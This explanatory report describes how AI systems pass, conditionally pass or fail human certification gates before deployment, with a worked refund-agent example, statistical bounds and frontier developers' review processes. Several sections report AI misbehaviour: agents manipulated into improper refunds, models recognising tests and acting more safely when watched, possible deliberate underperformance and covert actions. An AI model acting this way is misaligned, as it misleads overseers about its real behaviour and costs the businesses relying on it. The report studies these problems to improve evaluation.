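# Human certification gates before AI deployment: how systems pass, pass with conditions or fail

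## What is a certification gate, and what does it decide?

A certification gate is a checkpoint in the development of an AI system. The system may not proceed until named people have reviewed the evidence and recorded one of three decisions. A pass allows the organisation to deploy the system as proposed. A conditional pass allows deployment only within stated limits or with stated duties, such as restricted access, monitoring or an expiry date. A fail rules out deployment as proposed, though the developers may fix the system and resubmit it.

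Many organisations hold reviews of this kind under other names, such as launch reviews, go-live decisions or model approvals. Their names for the verdicts also vary, so this report uses "pass", "conditional pass" and "fail" as general terms. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) hold gates, and so do banks, government departments and ordinary firms that buy a model to use in their work. One product can therefore go through two gates, first when the developer decides whether to release the model and later when the buyer decides whether to use it for a particular task.

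### A refund agent comes up for review

In a hypothetical case, an online furniture shop wants an AI agent to deal with customers. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. This one can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $300 without human approval. The shop bought the underlying model from a developer, then wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment system itself.

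The review needs a fixed description of the system and its proposed use, including the version, instructions, tools and customers. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a method for qualifying agents inside companies that tests human supervision along with the agent. An "oversight policy" specifies when the agent may act alone and when a person may step in, and the method freezes that policy before testing it on cases reserved for the purpose. By that standard, the shop only has to decide whether this agent, with these staff supervising it, can handle refunds on furniture orders.

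The next step is to gather evidence, mostly from evaluations, which test what a system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its protections hold. The shop's engineers run 1,000 simulated conversations. In 900 the customer makes an ordinary request, and in the other 100 the customer argues, pleads or lies to get a refund that shop policy forbids. The agent handles 962 conversations correctly. Twenty of the 38 errors are small mistakes in ordinary conversations, such as a wrong delivery date. In the other 18, all from the 100 hard conversations, the agent gives a refund it should have refused, and 14 of those refunds are for more than $50.

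Gates can give some kinds of evidence more weight than others. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, requires evidence from the code or something stronger before it passes nearly any capability. It records capabilities supported only by documentation separately, as "passed on documentation". *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), scores teams' answers to assessors on a four-point scale. The answer "We have tested this" earns one point. Full marks require a test result, a control that addresses it, a named owner for the control and a plan to revise it.

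A gate needs criteria for judging the evidence. Many criteria are thresholds, meaning levels of capability, error or risk that are fixed in advance and change what the gate requires or permits. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, asks that each test requirement include the claim at issue, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. The shop took a simpler approach and set two thresholds before testing began. The agent had to handle at least 95% of conversations correctly, and it could make at most one improper refund above $50 in the hard set. It meets the first threshold with 96.2% but misses the second by a wide margin. *AI-GRACE* warns that an aggregate accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors, as it does here.

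A reviewer examines the evidence and makes a recommendation to an approver, who has the authority to decide. The shop's reviewer is a risk analyst who had no part in building the agent. She reads the 18 transcripts and finds that in most of them the customer claimed that a staff member had already promised the money. She recommends a safeguard, which is any measure that lowers risk, such as an access limit, a security control or a classifier that flags misuse. Her proposed cap would let the agent refund up to $50 alone and require staff to approve anything larger.

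The engineers add the cap and rerun the 100 hard conversations. The agent still pays out wrongly in 16 of them, but never more than $50. The risk that remains after the safeguards take effect is called the residual risk. If the shop expects 200 such conversations a month, and real customers behave like the simulated ones, it would lose at most 32 refunds of $50, or $1,600 a month. That figure assumes that staff check the larger requests before approving them.

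The engineers argue in writing that the cap limits each loss, that staff see every larger request, and that weekly checks of the logs should reveal a rise in wrongful refunds before it becomes expensive. A safety case is a structured argument like this one, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives the reviewer specific claims to challenge. For example, if nobody has checked that the logs record refunds correctly, the claim about weekly checks has no support.

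The approver, who is the head of customer operations, accepts the residual risk and signs a conditional pass. The written decision names the version, the $50 cap, the weekly log check and an expiry date 90 days away, and it gives reasons. It also requires the rollout to start with two weeks of internal deployment, when only the shop's own staff will use the agent, to draft replies. External deployment, meaning release to customers or the public, comes afterwards. The internal stage is a low-stakes trial for a shop, but at a frontier developer it can carry serious risk, because staff may give a new model access to code and computing systems long before any customer sees it.

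The approver should be obvious but sometimes isn't. In one passage of the UK reference model, a departmental assurance board approves go-live, but in the table of responsibilities, a single senior responsible owner is accountable for that decision and the board is only consulted. A department that adopted the model would have to decide which of them can refuse approval.

The last part of a gate is a rule for when to review the system again. The shop's decision covers one version of one agent, and it lapses if the developer replaces the underlying model. CDDO lists five kinds of change that require a new check: an edit to the prompt or configuration, retraining, a new version, a change of model by the supplier, and an update to the documents the system uses. When the supplier makes a change, the default is to pause the service until someone revalidates it.

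### Build checks, monitoring and legal certificates

Software teams have long used automated checks that run whenever an engineer changes the code and block the build if a test fails. People sometimes call these checks gates too. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes one for company agents. An agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests is "Approved" and may deploy. An agent that passes less than 80% is "Rejected", and the software blocks it. Agents that score in between go to a human operator with a set level of authority, and only they face a certification gate in the sense used here. Under this rule, the furniture shop's agent, which scored 96.2%, would have gone live with its $300 limit unchanged, and nobody would have had to read the 18 transcripts.

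Monitoring begins after the gate. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides its checklist for organisations into the periods before, during and after deployment, but some items span more than one period. For example, a company has to set up logging of the agent's actions before deployment if it wants to debug failures later. Some faults may appear only in use. Amla (2026), in *preventing agentic ai drift*, describes a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy after a customer talked it into one and then left a glowing public review. The story is weak evidence because it is an anecdote in an article by an executive of Kyndryl, a technology services firm, but a fixed set of test conversations could easily miss the fault it describes.

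ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-communications agent because of governance failures. Among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature, the share was 81%. Sinch, the communications company that commissioned the poll, interprets the higher share as a sign that better monitoring finds more failures. That seems plausible, though Sinch has a commercial interest in this explanation, and organisations with mature guardrails may also run more agents. Either way, the poll suggests that many failures get past approval before release and have to be caught by monitoring.

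Legal certification differs from an internal gate in who decides and how much outsiders can rely on the decision. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met pre-established criteria. In a regulated field, that body usually needs accreditation, which is formal recognition that it is competent to certify. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme they developed with CertX, a certification company. The applicant assesses its system's risk, the certifier verifies that assessment, and the applicant must then meet objectives in areas such as reliability, transparency and human oversight. The scheme has 139 objectives and lists 260 ways of complying with them.

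Such certification can be voluntary, or the law can require it before release, in which case it amounts to a licence. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system and noted the worry that licensing would favour established companies. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a global standard for high-risk systems, with revocable certificates that turn technical evaluation into legal authority. The furniture shop's signed decision binds its own staff but carries no legal authority. Even with a certificate from outside, the shop would still have to decide whether to switch the agent on.

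### Where staged review comes from

Engineers and managers were stopping projects at fixed points long before language models existed. *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (Cooper, 1994) traces the commercial version to a process based on NASA's practice in the 1960s. NASA still divides a project into phases separated by Key Decision Points, at which a "decision authority" judges whether the project is ready to go on. The authority can let a project proceed with "liens" that it should clear within an agreed time (NASA, 2019). A project that fails may try again after fixing its deficiencies, or NASA may terminate it.

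NASA certifies rocket launches through a formal series of reviews. Its *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005) sets out a review of the launch vehicle roughly 30 to 60 days before launch, a flight readiness review in the last days, and a launch readiness review no later than the day before. The launch readiness review ends with the signing of a Certificate of Flight Readiness. The signatories include the programme manager, the mission director for the spacecraft, the contractor's representative and technical authorities who are independent of the programme. Named people at NASA and its contractor therefore certify the launch, without an outside certifier. NASA also separates reviewing from deciding. At its Ames Research Center, the chair of a review team develops the review criteria and then presents an assessment of residual risk to a separate board.

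Robert Cooper, a researcher on product development, turned staged review into a management system for companies. *The Stage-Gate Model* dates the term "Stage-Gate" to 1988. Before each stage of work, a project team brings agreed deliverables to a group of senior managers, the gatekeepers, who judge them against set criteria and choose between Go, Kill, Hold and Recycle. These gates exist mainly to allocate money and people, so a safe product can fail a gate because it has no market. Cooper cites one study in which 88% of US firms that develop products used the method, and another that found about 54% of firms worldwide using it or something similar. The higher figure calls for some caution because Cooper holds the trademark in Canada and Europe. In 1994 Cooper criticized the stage-gate systems of the day as slow and bureaucratic, and proposed "fuzzy gates" that would be situational and conditional.

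Banks first faced this problem with statistical models, such as those used to manage financial risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators to replace guidance from 2011, says banks should generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent business need forces earlier use, the bank should consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring, which amounts to a conditional pass. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get things changed. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that wanted to use the furniture shop's refund agent would have to borrow the principles and work out the details itself.

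These practices use different words for their verdicts, and the fit with the three outcomes is loose in places.

| Practice | Pass | Conditional pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, Key Decision Points | Go | Go, with liens | No-go, then another attempt or termination |
| Cooper, product development | Go | None listed | Kill, Hold or Recycle |
| CDDO, decision on live service | Go live | Limited live | Delay or Reassess |
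| *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* | Approved | Conditional | Rejected |

Hold and Recycle count as fails here because the project cannot go ahead as proposed, even if product teams wouldn't call them that.

### Why a person still decides

Software that can run and score the tests could also issue the verdict, and for some purposes it should, because it applies a threshold consistently and is not swayed by a launch date. One reason to keep a human decision is that a score covers only what somebody chose to measure. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a readiness index that adds evidence on context, compliance and governance to the usual tests of behaviour, and it treats a high behavioural score as one input to the release decision. No test result could settle whether $1,600 a month is a fair price for the furniture shop to pay for faster service, or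 whether the shop minds rewarding customers who lie. Somebody has to make those judgments. Even under a fully automatic rule, a person made them earlier by choosing the threshold, perhaps without these customers in mind.

A certification gate also makes sure that someone in the organisation has decided to accept the system's risk, and it leaves a record of what that person knew. The organisation will answer for what the system does whether or not anyone made that decision. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket, although no such policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

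Human reviewers may not be good at deciding whether an AI system should be deployed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which defends human judgment as a structural requirement for autonomous AI, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Together, they did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People checking AI output missed errors and sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. Checking single outputs is a different task from approving a deployment, so these findings apply only in part, but they are a reason not to assume that human approval adds safety. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that people who oversee AI without adequate evidence, time and powers may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

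It is sensible to let software reject systems but leave approval to people. An automatic block can stop a system that misses a mandatory requirement, so reviewers can spend their time on systems whose scores look acceptable. The furniture shop's agent had an acceptable overall score, but reviewers changed the decision after reading the transcripts. NASA restricts even its own experts shortly before launch. About five minutes before launch, everyone polled must answer "Go", and once the terminal countdown has started, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint.

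## How do evaluation results become a verdict?

Reviewers need a decision rule to turn test results into a verdict. The simplest rule combines all the results into one score and compares it with a cut-off. A more demanding rule sets a separate minimum score for each quality that matters, such as accuracy or resistance to manipulation, and fails a system that misses any of them. Under statistical certification, a system passes only if the tests rule out a failure rate above an agreed level. The choice of rule matters because a system with an excellent average can still do badly on the quality reviewers worry about most.

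### Aggregate scoring

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* bases the verdict on an aggregate score. An agent with a pass rate of 0.95 or more is approved, one below 0.80 is blocked, and anything in between goes to a human operator. The rule is easy to explain and leaves little to argue about once the results are in.

The score depends heavily on the mix of tests. The furniture shop's refund agent handled 97.8% of ordinary requests correctly but only 82% of hard ones. It scored 96.2% overall because 900 of its 1,000 test conversations were ordinary requests. With 500 of each and the same error rates, it would have scored 89.9% and gone to a human for review instead of straight into use.

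The cut-offs, 0.95 and 0.80, are also somewhat arbitrary. Thanh Luong Tuan and Abhijit Sanyal, who developed the method, call them illustrative and have not calibrated them against failures in real deployments. No agent in their pilot study reached 0.95.

A high score also means little if the tests leave out important rules. Tuan and Sanyal used four methods to have a language model write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, then compared the scenarios with a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. The best method covered 48.3% of the requirements on average. When they planted 25 faults in the agents, the tests caught between 40% and 57% of them, depending on the method. An agent could therefore pass nearly every test while about half of the rules it must follow went unchecked. Tuan and Sanyal would require 95% coverage before issuing a certificate, about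 twice the average coverage of their best method.

Averages also give every error the same weight. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent for money-laundering checks processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. It missed them because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is legally liable for such misses, but each one lowers a pass rate only as much as a wrong delivery date would.

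### Minimum thresholds

Under the rule in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, good results in one area cannot make up for bad results in another. Assessors score a deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk of harm (R), alignment with intended goals and professional norms (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C), and auditability (T), which covers logs and records. They approve it only if

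min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold for that country and use. The lowest score decides the outcome. (The formula makes sense only if a high score for risk means that the risk is low.) Before any scoring, assessors check that all the required evidence exists. If some is missing, they deny the application or send it to a human reviewer.

Suppose the furniture shop had required 95% on ordinary and hard conversations separately. Its agent would have passed aggregate scoring with 96.2% but failed the separate requirements, because it handled only 82 of the 100 hard conversations correctly.

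In safety-critical uses, the proposal also requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to clear the bar. The confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the results. If the shop's engineers improved the agent until it handled 96 of the 100 hard conversations correctly, it would appear to meet a 95% bar. But with so few conversations, the results show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least 91.1%, so the agent would still fail. It could make at most one mistake in 100 conversations and still clear the bar. The shop's original limit of one improper refund above $50 in the hard set was about this strict.

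One drawback of requiring a system to meet every threshold is that a sound system can fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of five thresholds, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance of meeting them all. That risk of wrongful failure may be acceptable for a system used in a hospital but too high for a tool that sorts office mail. *AI Deployment Authorisation* allows weighted averages for low-risk administrative systems, where strong scores can again hide weak ones but should do the least damage.

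### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, take their model from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. In their procedure, a public authority first sets the failure rate it will tolerate, δ, and the range of inputs to which the limit applies, ε. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes only if that bound is at or below δ. Engineers can't derive δ themselves. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, since both reflect how much harm a society will accept in return for some benefit.

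For an image-recognition network, the developer would take a photograph, make many slightly altered copies and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If those values follow a bell curve, the developer can estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. Averaging the estimates over many photographs and adding a margin for sampling error gives the upper bound. On networks small enough for an exact count, the estimates came within 1% of the true figure. The bell-curve assumption often fails for language models given text with random typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The method also covers only accidental errors, so a certificate would provide little assurance about customers who lie to get refunds.

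Very low limits cannot be verified by testing in practice. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and a δ of one in a billion. They note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. At 99% confidence, the required size is roughly 2.3 billion billion samples. Counting failure-free trials would take far fewer, but still about 4.6 billion.

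### How many clean trials are enough?

For looser limits the arithmetic is manageable. Suppose a company tolerates a failure rate of 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and wants 95% confidence. Its agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 clean trials would be (1 − p)^300. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

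Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the upper bound on the failure rate, which is 1% here. The perfect record is therefore compatible with a failure rate ten times the limit. The agent needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

Now suppose the company runs 3,000 trials and the agent fails twice. The observed failure rate is 0.07%, which is below the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.21%. The agent may be several times safer than the company requires or twice as dangerous as it allows.

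| Result | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | Finding against a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% | 0.99% | Not enough evidence |
| 0 failures in 3,000 | 0% | Just under 0.10% | Within the limit |
| 2 failures in 3,000 | 0.01% | 0.21% | Not enough evidence |
| 7 failures in 3,000 | 0.11% | 0.44% | Over the limit |

One to six failures in 3,000 trials is too few to fail a system and too many to pass it. Good systems often land in this range. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control policies in simulation, reports a similar pattern at a much looser standard. About 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but the number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

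### "Failed" and "not enough evidence"

An agent with seven failures in 3,000 trials needs repair, while one with two may need only more testing. Neither can go live as proposed, so an organisation that records only the verdict won't be able to tell later which agent needed repair.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that propose changes to themselves. A rejected change and an inconclusive one both leave the existing version in place, but the log should record them differently because they call for different work. The agent with two failures would need about 6,300 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to 0.1%. The paper permits extra sampling only if testers planned it beforehand or used a method that stays valid under repeated checks, because otherwise a team could keep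 testing until the agent passed by chance. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a formal reason to pass an agent only when the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the required pass rate. Under this rule, an agent whose true rate is below the requirement will pass no more often than the chosen error level, such as 5%.

In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) builds the distinction into software that decides whether a pilot project may expand. In an invented scenario, a company handles 300 cases a day in its pilot and wants to handle 1,644. One case in 100 is an unsafe attempt, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. At the pilot's volume, losses would be $219,000 a year even without checks, so staying under the limit is not evidence that the checks work. At the larger volume, losses without checks would reach $1.2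 million, so the checks would have to stop 75% of unsafe attempts. Staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they would stop only 31% of all unsafe attempts.

To find out how well a control works, the company plants unsafe attempts in live traffic and counts how many the control catches. If the control catches 59 of 59, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that it stops at least 95% of such attempts. Catching 58 of 58 is not quite enough. To reach the same conclusion with one miss, the company needs 93 attempts, and with two misses it needs 124. The software never rates a control higher than these tests support, or higher than the control was designed to achieve.

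The check then has three possible results. It returns "fail" if losses would be too high even with the control working as designed, or even on the most favourable reading of the tests. It returns "pass" if losses stay within the limit using only the credited performance. It returns "insufficient" in the remaining cases, where the design looks adequate but the tests are too few or don't apply at the larger volume. A fail sends the project back for redesign, while an insufficient result extends the pilot unless something else fails. If the tests apply but are too few, the software also reports how many planted attempts it would need.

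An independent review of an earlier version found three ways around the check, each of which had produced an approval to expand:

- A control that supposedly stopped every unsafe attempt passed with no test evidence at all. The revised software returns "insufficient".
- A control that had caught none of 59 planted attempts passed because the software used its assumed performance instead. This is now a fail.
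- A control that had caught 59 of 59 attempts at pilot volume received full credit at the larger volume. The paperwork justified carrying over the financial benefits, with a discount, but said nothing about whether the control would still catch as much. This is now "insufficient".

Every case in the paper is synthetic, so the paper shows that the logic works as designed, but real companies might still make poor decisions with it. The order of the checks also gives a manager who wants to keep a project going a reason to submit weaker evidence. Srivastava describes a control that would leave losses of $827,820 a year, far above the limit. If the company submits only pilot-volume tests, the result is "insufficient", and the pilot continues but can't expand. If it submits full-volume tests, the result is "fail", which also rules out expansion.

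### Assumptions behind the bound

A confidence bound accounts for luck in sampling, but it assumes that the trials resemble real use and that someone has labelled the failures correctly. If an AI judge marks 3,000 trials as clean but misses 30% of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.14%, above the 0.1% limit.

The trials may also happen under different conditions from the deployment. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers agents that are allowed to act alone after a run of human-approved actions. Ten clean approvals are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%, and an agent's repeated actions on the same resource tend to be correlated, so they provide less evidence than independent trials. Even a long run would measure how often the agent fails while a human checks its actions, and that check ends once the agent acts alone.

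A low failure rate per action can also add up to near-certain failure over many actions. The same paper calculates that an agent held to a 0.5% failure rate has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions. At 0.1%, the chance is still 63%.

Some bounds depend partly on assumptions. *READY or Not* uses 375 clinical cases to report a 95% lower bound on the combined success rate of an agent and its human reviewers. It calculates the uncertainty for the cases the agent handles alone, but assumes a fixed success rate for the cases that go to people. If the reviewers do worse than assumed, the system's success rate can fall below the reported bound. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that people may misuse certificates like these as unconditional safety claims when they depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

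### Weak elicitation

Some evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. The main worry is that the model will look safer than it is, which happens if testers do elicitation badly. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through good prompts, tools and enough attempts. Three hundred failed attempts put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, but only for the prompts the testers used. Even a 1% success rate would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries.

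*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell a test from real use, and shows how much the choice of questions can affect a model's score. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. *EvalDetectBench* instead selects up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. One question was useful for five of the six models in a comparison but did no better than chance on GPT-5.4. The fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is more than half of the 0.13 gap between the weakest and strongest models in the study, and enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

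Testers can prove that a model has a capability by getting it to succeed once, but they can't prove that it lacks one, however often it fails. Reviewers can ask how hard the testers tried, whether they tuned their prompts to this model, and whether they gave it the tools an attacker would have. They still have to judge whether that was enough. A model might also underperform on purpose, and better prompts may not fix that.

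### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* asked 12 models to tell evaluation transcripts from real-use ones, drawn from a set of 746. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best, so the problem seems to be growing. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

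It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. Where the reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those with continuous robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, the tests understate how dangerous the model would be in use. But the most test-like episodes may also have had the most obvious hazards, which would make any model more careful. In one episode, the model suspected a test and considered that refusing might be correct, but then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the liquid and did so.

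Experiments that intervene on the reasoning also disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and work by Knecht and colleagues, who found small effects at most on the answers of open-weight models. Models may also recognise a test without writing it down, so reviewers can't rely on reading the reasoning. I think the evidence doesn't support a standard correction, such as adding ten percentage points to every unsafe-action rate.

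Sometimes the tests cannot support a verdict. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments, and they made their GPT-5.4 predictions without seeing the outcomes. The approach suits a developer with a lot of traffic, but a furniture shop launching its first agent has none to replay. Replayed conversations may also keep traces of the model that originally produced them. *EvalDetectBench* found that this model still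 affected how test-like a conversation looked after researchers had regenerated the last nine messages.

### Harms nobody tested for

Testers can only count the kinds of failure they have thought of or come across. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. Ecologists face the same problem when they ask whether the next animal they see will belong to a new species. A classic estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If 40 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 4%.

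Developers usually want to check such a figure as they go and stop when it is low enough, but doing so would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. The new method allows it by tracking an imaginary gambler who repeatedly bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below the limit. The gambler wins a little after each session without a new kind of failure and loses more when one appears. Once the gambler has 20 times the original stake, the developer can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the limit.

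Li and colleagues tried this on a public dataset of 5,001 sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had helped them identify 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. With a cheap automated labeller and occasional checks against correct labels, it needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. So even after thousands of sessions, nearly one in ten further sessions might still reveal a new kind of failure. A coarser list of failures would make this chance lower, so reviewers should ask how the developer decided what counts as a new kind.

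The bound also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. Three thousand clean sessions cannot rule out an event that happens once in 1,000 sessions. If that event would cost $10 million, the expected loss could be nearly $10,000 per session. For even rarer and larger harms, no feasible amount of sampling helps, and reviewers have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the agent has access to anything that could cause such a loss.

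### Should people make the final decision?

The main argument for following a formula is that people find reasons to approve what they already want to approve. An approver who sees two failures in 3,000 trials can approve the system because 0.07% is below the 0.1% limit, although the true rate may be twice the limit. Srivastava's early software let an assumption override a control's record of 0 out of 59. A confident approver can make the same mistake, and a code review won't find it. Levy and Perl add that people who oversee high-volume automated decisions tend to defer to the machine. They argue that the authority should publish δ before testing, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.

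Evaluation needs human judgement because somebody has to choose the thresholds and decide which tests resemble real use and whether the testers tried hard enough. People can also notice when a number has become meaningless. A formula would have turned the test-aware model's results into a score, but the evaluator declined to assess the model.

These arguments conflict less if people use judgement at the right points. They should set the limits and choose the tests before they see any results. Afterwards, reviewers should be free to reject a system that met every limit, or to ask for more evidence, but not to approve one that missed a limit. This rule will hold back some good systems, including most of those that fail at half the tolerated rate and are tested in only 3,000 trials.

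An approver who thinks a rejection is too harsh can instead limit what the system is allowed to do. In Srivastava's scenario, at 1,644 cases a day, the most valuable control design would leave annual losses of $333,033, 11% over the limit. At 1,400 cases a day, losses would fall to $283,605 and the design would pass, provided tests at that volume support it. The company would keep its loss limit but give up about $300,000 a year in projected value.

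## Who decides at frontier AI companies, and on what evidence?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, top executives decide whether to deploy a frontier model. Specialists test the model, write up the evidence and give advice, and the board of directors has some power to intervene. Both companies set out these roles in safety frameworks, documents that describe how a developer will manage catastrophic risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly include the frameworks in their reporting requirements.

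### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could lead to such harm. Its process covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents for internal use only that are substantially more capable than earlier systems. An existing model must go through the process again if OpenAI changes its deployment so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

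OpenAI begins with automated tests. Attackers will try to get around a model's refusals, so the testers use a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software they have. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company.

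The SAG can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it has not and recommend no further action. If the automated results are inconclusive, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or attacks on the model by human experts.

The SAG weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold is not decisive on its own. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but one that answers them all might still be little help at the bench. Ruling out a capability this way depends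 on good elicitation, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes proceeded as if the model had.

For a model over a threshold, OpenAI staff also write a Safeguards Report, which the company introduced in 2025. It lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and the safeguards meant to prevent each one. It also covers how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any weaknesses in the evidence.

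Suppose a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The report might claim that the model refuses such requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors catch the few who succeed, and that only vetted researchers can use a less restricted version. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as how much effort expert attackers needed to get past the refusals, or how long the monitors took to stop an abusive account.

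The SAG reads both reports alongside OpenAI's analysis of how the harm could happen. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then make one of three findings:

- The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI should deploy the model.
- The safeguards need further evaluation before the group can judge them.
- The safeguards are not sufficient, so OpenAI should change the conditions of deployment or strengthen the safeguards.

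These findings roughly correspond to a pass, "not enough evidence" and a fail. A fail can also lead to a conditional pass if OpenAI accepts the alternative conditions the SAG suggests. The framework directs the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

### Who can overrule the Safety Advisory Group?

The SAG reviews, but "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, accepts any residual risk and makes the go or no-go decision. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also chooses the chair, who makes the final call when the group needs one.

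OpenAI's board has authority over the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but the framework does not require the committee to approve a model before release. If the board reverses a decision after release, OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights that people have already downloaded.

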